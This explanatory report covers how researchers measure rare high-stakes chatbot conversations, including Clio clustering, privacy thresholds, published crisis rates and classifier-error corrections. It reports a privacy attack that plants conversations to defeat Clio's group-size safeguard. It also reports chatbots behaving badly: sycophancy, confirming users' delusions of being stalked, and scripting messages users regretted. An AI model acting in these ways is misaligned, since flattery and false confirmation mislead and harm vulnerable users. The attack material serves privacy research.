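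Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure prevalence and clusters to understand what each category contains. Two clustering runs on the same data produce different groups, so a difference in size between groups may come from the run rather than the data. The group descriptions also tend to be alarmist. The model is prompted to describe harmful content specifically, and Anthropic found that descriptions could label ordinary agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy".

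If a labelling question asks what went wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", the model will find a fault in every one. Analysts may not notice, because they can't read the conversations. The outside teams tested their questions on WildChat first, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual. Anthropic removed all the results for one question because it suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions. Labelling also covers only what someone thought to ask about, whereas clustering can reveal common problems that nobody anticipated.

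A company may still suppress a small count. Anthropic withholds any category with too few users, although readers can sometimes work out the missing number. If 70% of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, the remaining conversation must show high frustration. Tucker-Ray and colleagues had a model answer 21 yes/no questions about each conversation, but they published the answers only as shares within groups of 50 or more, which left out conversations in the deleted groups. To report how often a rare kind of conversation occurs, the company has to count the label across the whole sample and publish the count even when it is small.

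Screening before clustering solves only part of the problem. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Claude to pick out conversations related to American politics or voting, then clustered only those. A similar screen for medicines taken by mistake would keep the ten cases from being lost among thousands of routine questions. But ten is still below the threshold, so the group would be deleted unless the analyst screened at least five times as many conversations.

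### Different rules for safety investigations

When Anthropic investigates abuse, it switches off the size thresholds and the privacy audit. A few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts and, if a group looks suspicious, read its conversations. Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases that ended in bans: automated accounts generating search-engine spam, accounts using one elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and accounts reselling access to Claude.

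All three cases involved a lot of traffic. In the spam case, no single conversation broke the rules, and the pattern became visible only when Clio grouped conversations from many accounts. Clustering is good at finding this kind of coordinated activity. Switching off the thresholds keeps small groups from being deleted, but the sample can still miss a rare conversation, or k-means can put it in a larger cluster. Anthropic keeps its values of *k* secret because they could reveal how much coordinated activity would go undetected.

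Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check their safety classifiers, the automated systems that flag harmful conversations. A model gave each of 500,000 randomly sampled conversations a concern score from 1 (benign) to 5 (needs immediate review). For each group of conversations, they compared the average score with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation across groups was 0.71, so either measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other. In a separate check on 200 conversations, the model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human scores.

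In these disagreements, the classifiers had wrongly flagged groups of conversations about résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They had also missed many translations of sexually explicit text and flagged only 31% of a group devoted to unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

But this comparison uses group averages, so it can't show whether the classifiers catch rare cases. If ten conversations in a group of 1,000 score 5 and the rest score 1, the average is only 1.04. Tamkin and colleagues left groups with averages below 1.75 off their published chart to keep it readable. The scores also measure how harmful a conversation looks from a safety perspective, and a parent's question about a swallowed pill may look benign.

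### What the thresholds protect

A description of a small enough group can identify a person, so Tamkin and colleagues count a detail as private if it could identify an individual or a small organisation or village. In a test on 5,000 conversations, private information by this standard appeared in about 10% of the raw texts, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions.

High-stakes conversations are often the ones that would do the most damage if exposed. Anthropic's privacy guidance compares two groups that an outsider has narrowed down to twenty people. This does little harm if the group is about swimming, but it is a serious concern if the group is about ending a relationship. A group about suicide or a possible crime therefore needs a higher minimum size than one about recipes. This minimum protects people in rare emergencies, but it also hides their conversations from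 evaluators.

Thresholds offer less protection against deliberate attacks. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that an attacker can plant conversations resembling a target's, so that the target's group reaches the minimum size while containing only one real person. They tested the attack on their own copy of Clio, using invented medical conversations mixed with real ones from WildChat. When Claude models ran the system and the attacker already knew the target's age, gender and five symptoms, the attack revealed the target's disease in 26% of cases with 1,000 conversations analysed, and in 2% with 100,000. The audit step, in which a model checks descriptions for private details, caught none of the successful attacks, even with a stronger model.

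Anthropic considers such an attack impractical on its real system because it publishes a sample's dates only after the study, and the planted conversations would have to be randomly sampled from a very large volume of traffic. It also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the published results, and they identified nobody. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider that outside researchers, or people they know, might plant conversations knowing a study's design. The evidence partly supports both sides, since the attack becomes much less effective as samples grow, but 2% of targets is still a lot of people if each has disclosed an illness.

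The Imperial team linked one group to a popular open-source project because the description repeated distinctive phrases. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially, which will hide more rare topics.

### Newer tools at Google, OpenAI and Microsoft

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system like Clio, built by Google researchers, that replaces informal safeguards with differential privacy. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can influence what gets published. Adding or removing any single conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stricter privacy and more random noise. The system adds noise to the clustering and to the group sizes, skips any group whose noisy size is too small, and describes the rest using only common keywords.

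Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M and compared its topics with those found by a version of Clio. At the loosest privacy setting, Urania produced about 3,700 groups and covered 72% of the Clio version's topics. At the strictest, it produced about 300 groups and covered 8%. The first step towards stricter privacy removed 11% of the groups but reduced topic coverage by 36%, from 72% to 46%. Liu and colleagues suspect that Urania systematically excludes some types of conversation, though they couldn't tell which. Tucker-Ray and colleagues have already used Urania on private logs, in their study of 2.1 million Gemini conversations.

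A more recent Google system explains why discovery needs a threshold. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, let a model propose categories as it reads the data, then keep a category only if its count plus random noise exceeds

τ = 1 + σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − δ),

where σ is the amount of noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The formula ensures that a category found in only one conversation has a probability of just δ of being published, since its name alone could give that person away. If σ is 10 and δ is one in 100,000, the threshold is about 44. A category with ten conversations would pass about four times in 10,000.

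A category that the analyst names in advance needs no such threshold, because its name reveals nothing about the data. The company can publish its count with noise added. With the same σ of 10, a true count of ten would usually be published as a number between −10 and 30. Readers could still infer that the pattern is unlikely to occur in more than about 30 of the million conversations, which they couldn't infer from a missing group. If the company adds less noise for this one question, with σ at 2, the published count will fall between 6 and 14 about 95% of the time.

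SHIP combines the two approaches. After discovering the common categories, it uses a model to suggest others from general knowledge, then sorts conversations into the combined list. On WildChat, answers to factual questions about the dataset were 12.7 percentage points more accurate when based on SHIP's output than on that of the best earlier private method. This figure averages many kinds of question, so it doesn't show how well SHIP counts rare categories. SHIP also still can't count a rare category unless the model suggests it.

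According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI's system removes personal details and then applies five classifiers, each with up to 333 fixed labels. It publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. The fixed labels avoid the need for k-means, but a label with ten users would still go unreported if the minimum applies to each label separately. Microsoft's system for health conversations is closer to Clio, because a model summarises the conversations, groups them and names the groups. An evaluator who wants the rate of a rare emergency from any of these companies should ask for a fixed label's total over the whole sample and the rule for withholding small counts.

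## Rates of consequential conversations reported by AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rates of consequential conversations from their private logs. These range from the quarter of ChatGPT's weekly users who ask about healthcare to the one in 10,000 ChatGPT messages that shows possible signs of psychosis or mania.

Several of the studies measure how often broad topics come up. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations for *How People Use ChatGPT*, which has the same title as the study of donated histories. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) covers health questions. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers emotional conversations, and its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers people asking what to do in their own lives. The rates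 for acute situations come from OpenAI's October 2025 post on sensitive conversations and from the study by Sharma and colleagues.

| Category | Rate and unit | Users and period | Source and labelling method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare, any question | 25% of weekly users; over 5% of messages | ChatGPT worldwide, published January 2026 | OpenAI, analysis of anonymised use |
| High-stakes tasks: irreversible, or with major public, financial or legal impact | 12% of conversations with an actionable task | Claude.ai, April–May 2026 | Shao and colleagues, Claude labels |
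| Personal guidance: "What should I do?" | About 6% of conversations, one per user | Claude.ai, March–April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labels |
| Emotional support, coaching, companionship or role play | 2.9% of conversations | Claude.ai Free and Pro plans, April 2025 | Anthropic, Claude labels |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% of messages | ChatGPT consumer plans, May 2024–June 2025 | Chatterji and colleagues, language-model labels |
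| Severe user vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% of conversations | Claude.ai, 12–19 December 2025 | Sharma and colleagues, screener, then Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users | ChatGPT, October 2025 | OpenAI, automated detection |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% of weekly users; 0.03% of messages | ChatGPT, October 2025 | OpenAI, automated detection |
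| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% of conversations | Claude.ai, 12–19 December 2025 | Sharma and colleagues, screener, then Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users; 0.01% of messages | ChatGPT, October 2025 | OpenAI, automated detection |
| Explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent | 0.05% of messages | ChatGPT, October 2025 | OpenAI, automated detection |

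### Health, personal advice and emotional support

OpenAI reported in January 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million regular users. One in four of them asks about healthcare each week, which is more than 200 million people. More than 40 million ask on any given day. Forty million a day over seven days is 280 million, and dividing that by 200 million gives an average of about 1.4 days a week per person.

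Many of these questions aren't about emergencies. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) lists understanding medical bills, spotting overcharges and appealing insurance denials among the uses, along with self-diagnosis by people who can't easily see a doctor. A denied claim for an operation can matter as much as a symptom, but the 25% figure counts both together with routine questions, such as those about vitamins.

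Anthropic's guidance study comes closer to high-stakes decisions because it counts only conversations in which people ask what they themselves should do. The study started with a million Claude.ai conversations, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and found 37,657 in which people sought guidance. Health and wellness made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Health and wellness guidance therefore accounts for about 1.6% of the filtered conversations and financial guidance for about 0.6%. The definition excludes requests for objective information, so it probably leaves out someone asking for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller but includes someone asking whether to take another tablet.

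The same study found that Claude was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with or praise the user, in 9% of guidance conversations and 25% of those about relationships. Sycophantic relationship guidance therefore made up about 0.18% of the filtered conversations. Guidance conversations are a much broader category than high-stakes conversations.

In its earlier study of emotional use, Anthropic classed 131,484 of 4,459,238 sampled conversations (2.9%) as affective, meaning that emotional or psychological needs motivated the user. Companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. The researchers left out story-writing and short role plays, and did not examine whether Claude reinforced delusions, so the 2.9% is not a measure of risk.

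Chatterji and colleagues found that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection and another 0.4% were for games and role play. At July 2025's volume of 18 billion messages a week, 1.9% is about 340 million messages a week. They contrast their result with a 2025 ranking by Zao-Sanders that put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI. Zao-Sanders collected examples by hand from Reddit, Quora and online articles, which probably contain more striking uses than ordinary ones. But the ChatGPT sample excludes users who gave their age as under 18, people who weren't logged in, those who had opted out of model training, and deleted conversations, so it would miss a conversation about an overdose that the user deleted.

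Anthropic's figures of 2.9% in 2025 and 6% in 2026 come from studies that counted different things, so they don't show that personal use doubled. For example, a question about which pension to choose is personal guidance but isn't emotional. Filtering for unique users also raises the share of personal topics if the heaviest users mostly write code. The days sampled can affect the share too, since Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report shows that personal use rises at weekends.

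The widest definition produces by far the largest share. Shao and colleagues classified 44% of conversations with an actionable task as "consequential", a tier that includes work that affects outsiders or is hard to undo, and another 12% as high-stakes, the tier above it. Anthropic summarised the combined 56% as over half of Claude conversations, but that figure excludes conversations with no actionable task. The two tiers make up about 37% of all conversations.

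The accuracy of these labels is also uncertain. For each question, Shao and colleagues compared a Claude model's answers with their own on ten WildChat conversations. The model's answers matched theirs 56% of the time at first, and they rewrote the prompts until all ten matched. They tuned the prompts on the same conversations they used to check them, so the final result doesn't show how well the prompts work on new ones.

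### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate of over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. At 800 million, OpenAI's October 2025 rates correspond to 1.2 million people a week (0.15%) who show explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, 1.2 million who show signs of heightened emotional attachment, and 560,000 who show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Because the groups overlap, the total is between 1.2 million and about 3 million people.

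A detection system flagged messages from these 560,000 people, but nobody diagnosed them. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The post gives no error rates for the system, so readers can't tell how many of the 560,000 were false alarms or how many people in crisis the system missed.

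OpenAI also warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers. If a system flags 0.01% of messages, wrongly flagging one more in every 10,000 would double the rate. OpenAI expects its estimates to change as it revises its definitions and methods, and says later figures may not be comparable with these. If next year's rate for psychosis or mania is twice as high, the cause could be a new classifier or a broader definition.

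The post describes ChatGPT's failures only in relative terms. After an update to GPT-5, the default model at the time, responses that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines became an estimated 65% less common in conversations about suicide or severe mental health symptoms, and about 80% less common in those showing emotional reliance. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. Without the starting rate, outsiders can't work out how many of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning received a bad response. Clinicians who graded answers for OpenAI also disagreed about what a bad response is, reaching the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time.

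### Why the rate per user is higher than the rate per message

Most of a flagged user's messages may be about something else, which is why the rate per message is lower. In July 2025, 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages, or about 25.7 each. If *u* is the share of users flagged, *m* the share of messages flagged and *N* the average number of messages per user, then the average number of flagged messages per flagged user is

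*m* × *N* / *u* = 0.01% × 25.7 / 0.07% ≈ 3.7

for psychosis or mania. For emotional attachment the result is about 5.1. These are rough figures. OpenAI's 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015% before rounding, which alone allows between about two and six messages for psychosis or mania. The calculation also assumes that people sent as many messages in October as in July. For suicide risk the formula gives 8.6, but that number means little because OpenAI used a broader definition for messages than for users.

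The averages probably hide large differences between people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Automatic classifiers checked their conversations for signs of emotional use, such as seeking support or expressing affection. For most classifiers, most users had fewer than 1% of their conversations flagged, while a small number had more than half flagged. A rate per message gives people in that small group much more weight than a rate per user does.

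Phang and colleagues chose these people for their heavy use, so the results don't give a rate for ChatGPT as a whole. In a separate set of 398,707 conversations, most of the classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text conversations. A company that measured only text would miss many emotional conversations if voice became popular.

The rate per user also depends on the period measured. If the same people show signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly share of users is also 0.15%. If they are different people each week, the yearly share of a fixed group of users is 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8%. The true figure must lie between these two, and it matters for deciding whether to focus help on a small group with lasting problems or a large group in brief crises.

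### Distorted beliefs and severe vulnerability on Claude

Sharma and colleagues studied how often conversations with Claude might "disempower" people. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts seldom show what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion.

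The researchers rated each kind of distortion potential from none to severe. For reality distortion, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, validating a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion or providing fabricated information is severe. Action distortion potential is severe when the user hands over many decisions across different parts of life. The researchers also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely: treating the chatbot as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability.

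Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first screened 1.5 million conversations and removed those with negligible relevance, such as purely technical work. It also removed conversations where the user showed malicious intent, since the researchers didn't think a chatbot should empower such users. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, then rated the remaining conversations on all seven scales. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also checked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user's regret. Finally, Clio grouped summaries of the conversations to show common patterns.

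Severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion was rare, occurring in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076%, or about 1,140 conversations. With that many cases, random sampling error is about 0.004 percentage points in either direction, so labelling mistakes are a greater concern.

In validation tests, the screener kept almost 90% of the conversations with any moderate or severe rating, so this step alone may make the published rates about a tenth too low. Over 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but a moderate case rated as severe also counts as within one level, and moderate cases are much more common than severe ones. The researchers' summaries of reality distortion drew on 7,200 moderate or severe conversations, at least six times the 1,140 rated severe. If Opus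 rated a tenth of the truly moderate cases as severe and made no other mistakes, about 670 of those 1,140 would actually be moderate. Sharma and colleagues say their rates are not high-precision estimates.

In one group of severe cases, according to the summaries, Claude repeatedly used words such as "CONFIRMED" when users described being stalked by relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies, and it treated technical glitches and coincidences as evidence. In many groups, the distortion grew as the conversation went on because users built new beliefs on each confirmation. Action distortion more often involved scripts for personal messages. Claude wrote users' romantic texts word for word and told them how many hours to wait before sending the next one.

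Signs of actual action distortion appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270. Some users sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had written and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Signs of actual reality distortion were more common, but most of those users continued to believe what Claude had confirmed.

The rates differ widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential of at least one kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about healthcare or about society and culture, and under 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of all traffic. If it grew to 60% and the other subjects shrank in proportion, relationship conversations would contribute a third fewer cases per million conversations overall, even if they were otherwise unchanged. The overall rate could therefore fall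 because the share of coding conversations grew, without the model becoming any safer.

About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, which is the study's closest measure of people in crisis. The summaries describe users facing domestic violence, bereavement, lost housing or suicidal thoughts, often several at once. Conversations with more vulnerable users were also more likely to show distortion potential, and that potential more often led to actual distortion. An average failure rate for all users would therefore understate the risk to these people.

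This rate is twice the 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users with signs of suicidal planning, even though a rate per user is usually higher than a rate per conversation. The most likely reason is that severe vulnerability includes many crises that don't involve suicide. Most conversations with moderate or severe vulnerability contained no explicit sign of self-harm. Claude and ChatGPT may also attract different people, and the two companies used different classifiers.

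### A rising trend in the conversations that users rated

To look for changes over time, Sharma and colleagues used over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than others. The share with moderate or severe distortion potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Signs of actual distortion rose in the summer and then fell at the end of the period.

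People who rate a conversation may differ from those who don't, and their reasons for rating can change. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 20 show worrying distortion potential and 300 are complaints about bad code. If a better model eliminates those complaints, the worrying share rises from 2% to 2.9%, even though there are still only 20 worrying conversations. Sharma and colleagues list this kind of shift as one possible explanation for the increase they observed. They also suggest that people may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or that more vulnerable people may have started giving ratings.

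A shift towards personal subjects explains only part of the increase, because the rates also rose within the riskiest subjects. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around the time of the sharp rise. The researchers don't attribute the increase to the new models alone, because it continued gradually over several months.

User ratings are an unreliable measure of harm. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential. Ratings were lower than average when users had acted on Claude's advice and shown regret, but higher than average when they had come to believe something false. A company that looked for failures only among conversations rated thumbs down would miss many in which users were pleased to have a false belief confirmed.

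### A small share of a very large number

Sharma and colleagues describe their rates as low, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, a figure they assume for illustration, 76,000 of them would have severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 would involve severe vulnerability. They expect rates to vary between companies, so a real chatbot's numbers could be quite different.

The share of conversations is more useful for understanding a typical user's experience and for deciding how many conversations to sample for an evaluation. A random sample of 10,000 Claude conversations would contain only about eight with severe reality distortion potential. The absolute number is more useful for deciding how much effort to put into the problem. If ChatGPT responded badly to 1% of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week, that would be 12,000 people, and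 at 10% it would be 120,000.

The count doesn't show that chatbots cause crises. Mental health symptoms exist in every society, as OpenAI points out, so a service with 800 million users will include many people who would be in distress even if they didn't use it. To find out whether ChatGPT worsens users' mental health, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, or follow the same people over time.

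Counts also grow as a service grows, even if the share stays the same. With 700 million weekly users, as in July 2025, 0.15% would be 1.05 million people rather than 1.2 million. Message counts can change faster. OpenAI's health report gives a figure of "billions" of healthcare messages a week, but 5% of the 18 billion weekly messages in July 2025 is only 0.9 billion. ChatGPT's traffic, which grew nearly sixfold in the year to June 2025, may have more than doubled by January 2026, or OpenAI may have also counted the chatbot's replies. Combining a share with a message count from another date can give a badly wrong total.

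### High-stakes subjects without a published rate

The published rates for acute situations mostly concern mental health. None of these studies gives a rate for physical emergencies such as chest pain, an overdose or a child who has swallowed medicine, although OpenAI reports on healthcare as a whole. They also give no rates for people who are facing arrest, deportation or eviction, or who have just lost their savings to fraud. Domestic violence and threats from other people appear in Sharma and colleagues' summaries only under the broader heading of vulnerability.

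Anthropic's guidance study found "many cases" of high-stakes questions about immigration, infant care, medication doses and credit card debt, but it did not count them separately. Some people in the study said they used Claude because they couldn't afford or reach a professional. They have more to lose from a bad answer than people who can check it with a doctor or lawyer, but no company has published the share of high-stakes conversations that comes from them.

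Shao and colleagues come closest to reporting a rate for high-stakes legal and financial conversations, placing about 24% of the conversations in that subject area in their high-stakes tier. Their definition is based on the task, so a frightened question about an arrest may not qualify. Converting the 24% to a share of all conversations would also require knowing what fraction of them are legal or financial.

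The samples that Anthropic gave to outside researchers also excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, including businesses that build Claude into their own products. A hospital's or bank's chatbot could have a much higher share of high-stakes conversations than Claude.ai. One company's rates also can't substitute for another's. Shayne Longpre, who co-led a project combining seven datasets of conversations with 52 models, told the MIT Media Lab that "no single company report tells the whole story".

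## Estimating a rare rate from a random sample with an imperfect classifier

An evaluator can estimate how often high-stakes conversations occur in a log by labelling a random sample and counting the high-stakes ones. The estimate will be off for two reasons. The sample may by chance contain a higher or lower proportion of high-stakes conversations than the full log, and the person or model doing the labelling will get some wrong. A bigger sample reduces the sampling error but not the labelling error, which is often the larger of the two when high-stakes conversations are rare.

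### How many conversations to sample

Suppose a share *p* of a log's conversations are high-stakes, and an evaluator samples *n* conversations and labels them all correctly. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true share, is

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*).

About 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. At a prevalence of 0.1%, an estimate from a sample of 10,000 conversations has a standard error of 0.032 percentage points, so most estimates fall between 0.04% and 0.16%. An error of 0.06 percentage points is more than half of the true rate.

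For rare categories, the relative error of the estimated rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of cases found, or 32% for ten cases and 10% for a hundred. An evaluator who wants to be within 20% of the true rate 95% of the time needs about 96 cases. Finding that many takes about 9,500 conversations at a prevalence of 1%, 96,000 at 0.1% and 960,000 at 0.01%.

If a sample contains no cases, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if cases could never occur, so a different calculation is needed. When the prevalence is *p*, the chance of finding no cases among *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper confidence limit of approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, an evaluator who reads 3,000 conversations and finds no cases can be 95% confident that the prevalence is below 0.1%.

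Both calculations assume independent observations, but messages from the same person tend to be alike. Suppose every user contributes *m* messages, and ρ is the correlation between the labels of two messages from the same user (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always match). Then *n* messages carry as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. For 10,000 messages from 1,000 users who sent ten each, a ρ of 0.3 gives about 2,700. If ρ is 1, the result is 1,000, the number of users. So if none of the 10,000 messages is a case, the upper limit on the rate is 0.03% when messages are independent and 0.3% when each user's messages all get the same label.

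Some users send many more messages than others, and evaluators can account for this by resampling whole users. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, resampled whole papers in the same way. It used a judge to estimate how often items from different reviewers were similar. To get a 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true rate in 95% of such studies, the researchers drew 82 papers at random from their 82, allowing repeats, and recalculated the rate using all the pairs from each paper drawn. They did this 10,000 times. The method fails if the sample contains no cases, because every resample will also contain none.

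### Why most flags are wrong when cases are rare

Few evaluators can pay doctors or lawyers to read 96,000 conversations, so most use a classifier. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity.

Someone who looks at the flagged conversations will want to know a third number, the share of them that are true cases. This is the positive predictive value, and it depends on prevalence. Out of all conversations, the classifier correctly flags a share equal to sensitivity × *p* and wrongly flags a share equal to (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*). Therefore

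positive predictive value = sensitivity × *p* / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

McKenzie and colleagues provide realistic numbers for high-stakes conversations. They trained probes, which are very small classifiers that read a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. If the chatbot is already running, a probe adds almost no computation. They estimate that their probes needed about a millionth of the computation of language-model classifiers with similar accuracy.

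The researchers trained the probes on synthetic data. GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, then turned them into about 8,000 messages in four languages and various tones. The researchers removed messages with giveaway words such as "minor". They tested the probes on six datasets compiled by others, including medical reports, doctor–patient dialogues, social media posts about mental health and requests designed to draw out harmful answers. None of these was a random sample of a chatbot's traffic. Each test set was half high-stakes and half low-stakes, and excluded ambiguous cases.

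At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes texts. The best language-model classifier caught 55%. Applying the probe's numbers to logs with different prevalences gives:

| Prevalence | Share of conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the test sets) | 22% | 98% |
| 8% | 4.4% | 79% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 1.04% | 4% |
| 0.01% | 1.004% | 0.4% |

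If 0.1% of a million conversations were high-stakes, the probe would flag 430 of those 1,000 conversations and 9,990 of the other 999,000. About 4% of its flags would be correct, compared with 98% on the balanced set. The better language-model classifier would reach only about 5%.

The middle column matters more for measuring prevalence. When the true rate falls tenfold, from 0.1% to 0.01%, the share of conversations flagged falls only from 1.04% to 1.004%, because nearly all the flags are false alarms and their number hardly changes. An evaluator who reported the flagged share as the prevalence would overstate it about tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second.

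A real log would also contain the borderline conversations that the test sets left out. If these made up a tenth of the non-cases and the probe flagged 10% of them, the overall false-positive rate would rise to 1.9%.

The probe also had other weaknesses. It flagged a message about picking up a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not after the researchers deleted the word "emergency". It gave a dangerous request lower scores when the request came after one for a Barcelona itinerary. On the mental health posts it did worse than nearly all the language-model classifiers, and McKenzie and colleagues don't know why. An evaluator who wanted to count crises would need a classifier that does well on this kind of text.

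Probes can still be useful as a first filter. McKenzie and colleagues propose setting them to catch more cases, even though this produces many more false alarms, and having a stronger model or a person examine the conversations they flag. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where a probe will run also improved it. But errors compound over two stages. If a filter keeps 90% of true cases and a judge recognises 90% of those, the final count includes only 81% of true cases.

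### Correcting the count for classifier errors

If an evaluator knows a classifier's error rates, they can work backwards from the flagged share to the true prevalence. The flagged share is the sum of correct and false flags:

flagged share = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges and shows when the uncorrected count is too high. The flagged share overstates prevalence below a threshold and understates it above. That threshold is the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive rate and the share of cases missed. For the probe, it is 1 / (1 + 57), or about 1.7%.

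An audit of a mental health chatbot provides a worked example. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, studied 20,000 conversations with Ash, a chatbot that the company Slingshot AI built for emotional support. They drew 600 at random and gave them to clinicians who couldn't see the judge's labels. The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 6. The judge had flagged 11, consisting of those 6 and 5 others. Its sensitivity was therefore 6/6, or 100%, and its specificity was 589/594, or 99.16%. The flagged share of 11/600, or 1.83%, corrects to

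(0.0183 + 0.9916 − 1) / (1 + 0.9916 − 1) ≈ 1.0%.

Here the correction only recovers the clinicians' count of 6 in 600, because the flagged share and the error rates come from the same conversations. It becomes useful when an evaluator applies the error rates to a larger set of conversations that no clinician has read.

An error in the judge's estimated sensitivity mostly scales the corrected prevalence up or down. With only 6 true cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%, and at 54% the corrected prevalence would be 1.9% rather than 1.0%. An error in specificity adds or subtracts a nearly fixed amount, which matters little when 20% of conversations are cases but can exceed the true rate when cases are rare.

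Suppose an evaluator used the same judge on a general chatbot where the true prevalence was 0.1%, and its error rates stayed the same. It would flag 0.94% of conversations. The corrected result depends on which specificity the evaluator assumes, and all the values below lie within the 95% confidence interval from the Ash study:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected prevalence (true value 0.1%) |
|---|---|
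| 98.1% | −0.98% |
| 99.0% | −0.06% |
| 99.16% | 0.10% |
| 99.3% | 0.24% |
| 99.7% | 0.64% |

A difference of 0.14 percentage points in specificity is enough to more than double the estimate. The estimate is negative whenever the flagged share is lower than the assumed false-positive rate, and researchers usually replace negative estimates with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the correction to study whether recommended products and films existed in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, specificity was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

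More human labels would help, but the evaluator would need a very large number. To estimate a 0.1% prevalence to within a fifth of its value, the evaluator has to know the false-positive rate to within about 0.02 percentage points. With a judge like Ash's, that takes roughly 800,000 human-labelled non-cases. Counting the cases directly would require people to read only 96,000 conversations, so at this prevalence, using the judge and correcting for its errors would take more human labelling.

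The judge's specificity might be much higher on a general log, where many conversations about code or recipes contain nothing it could mistake for suicidal thoughts, but the evaluator would still have to measure it there. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the prevalence changes, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether a conversation is truly a case. That assumption fails if the cases are subtler, or the non-cases more confusing, in one log than in the other.

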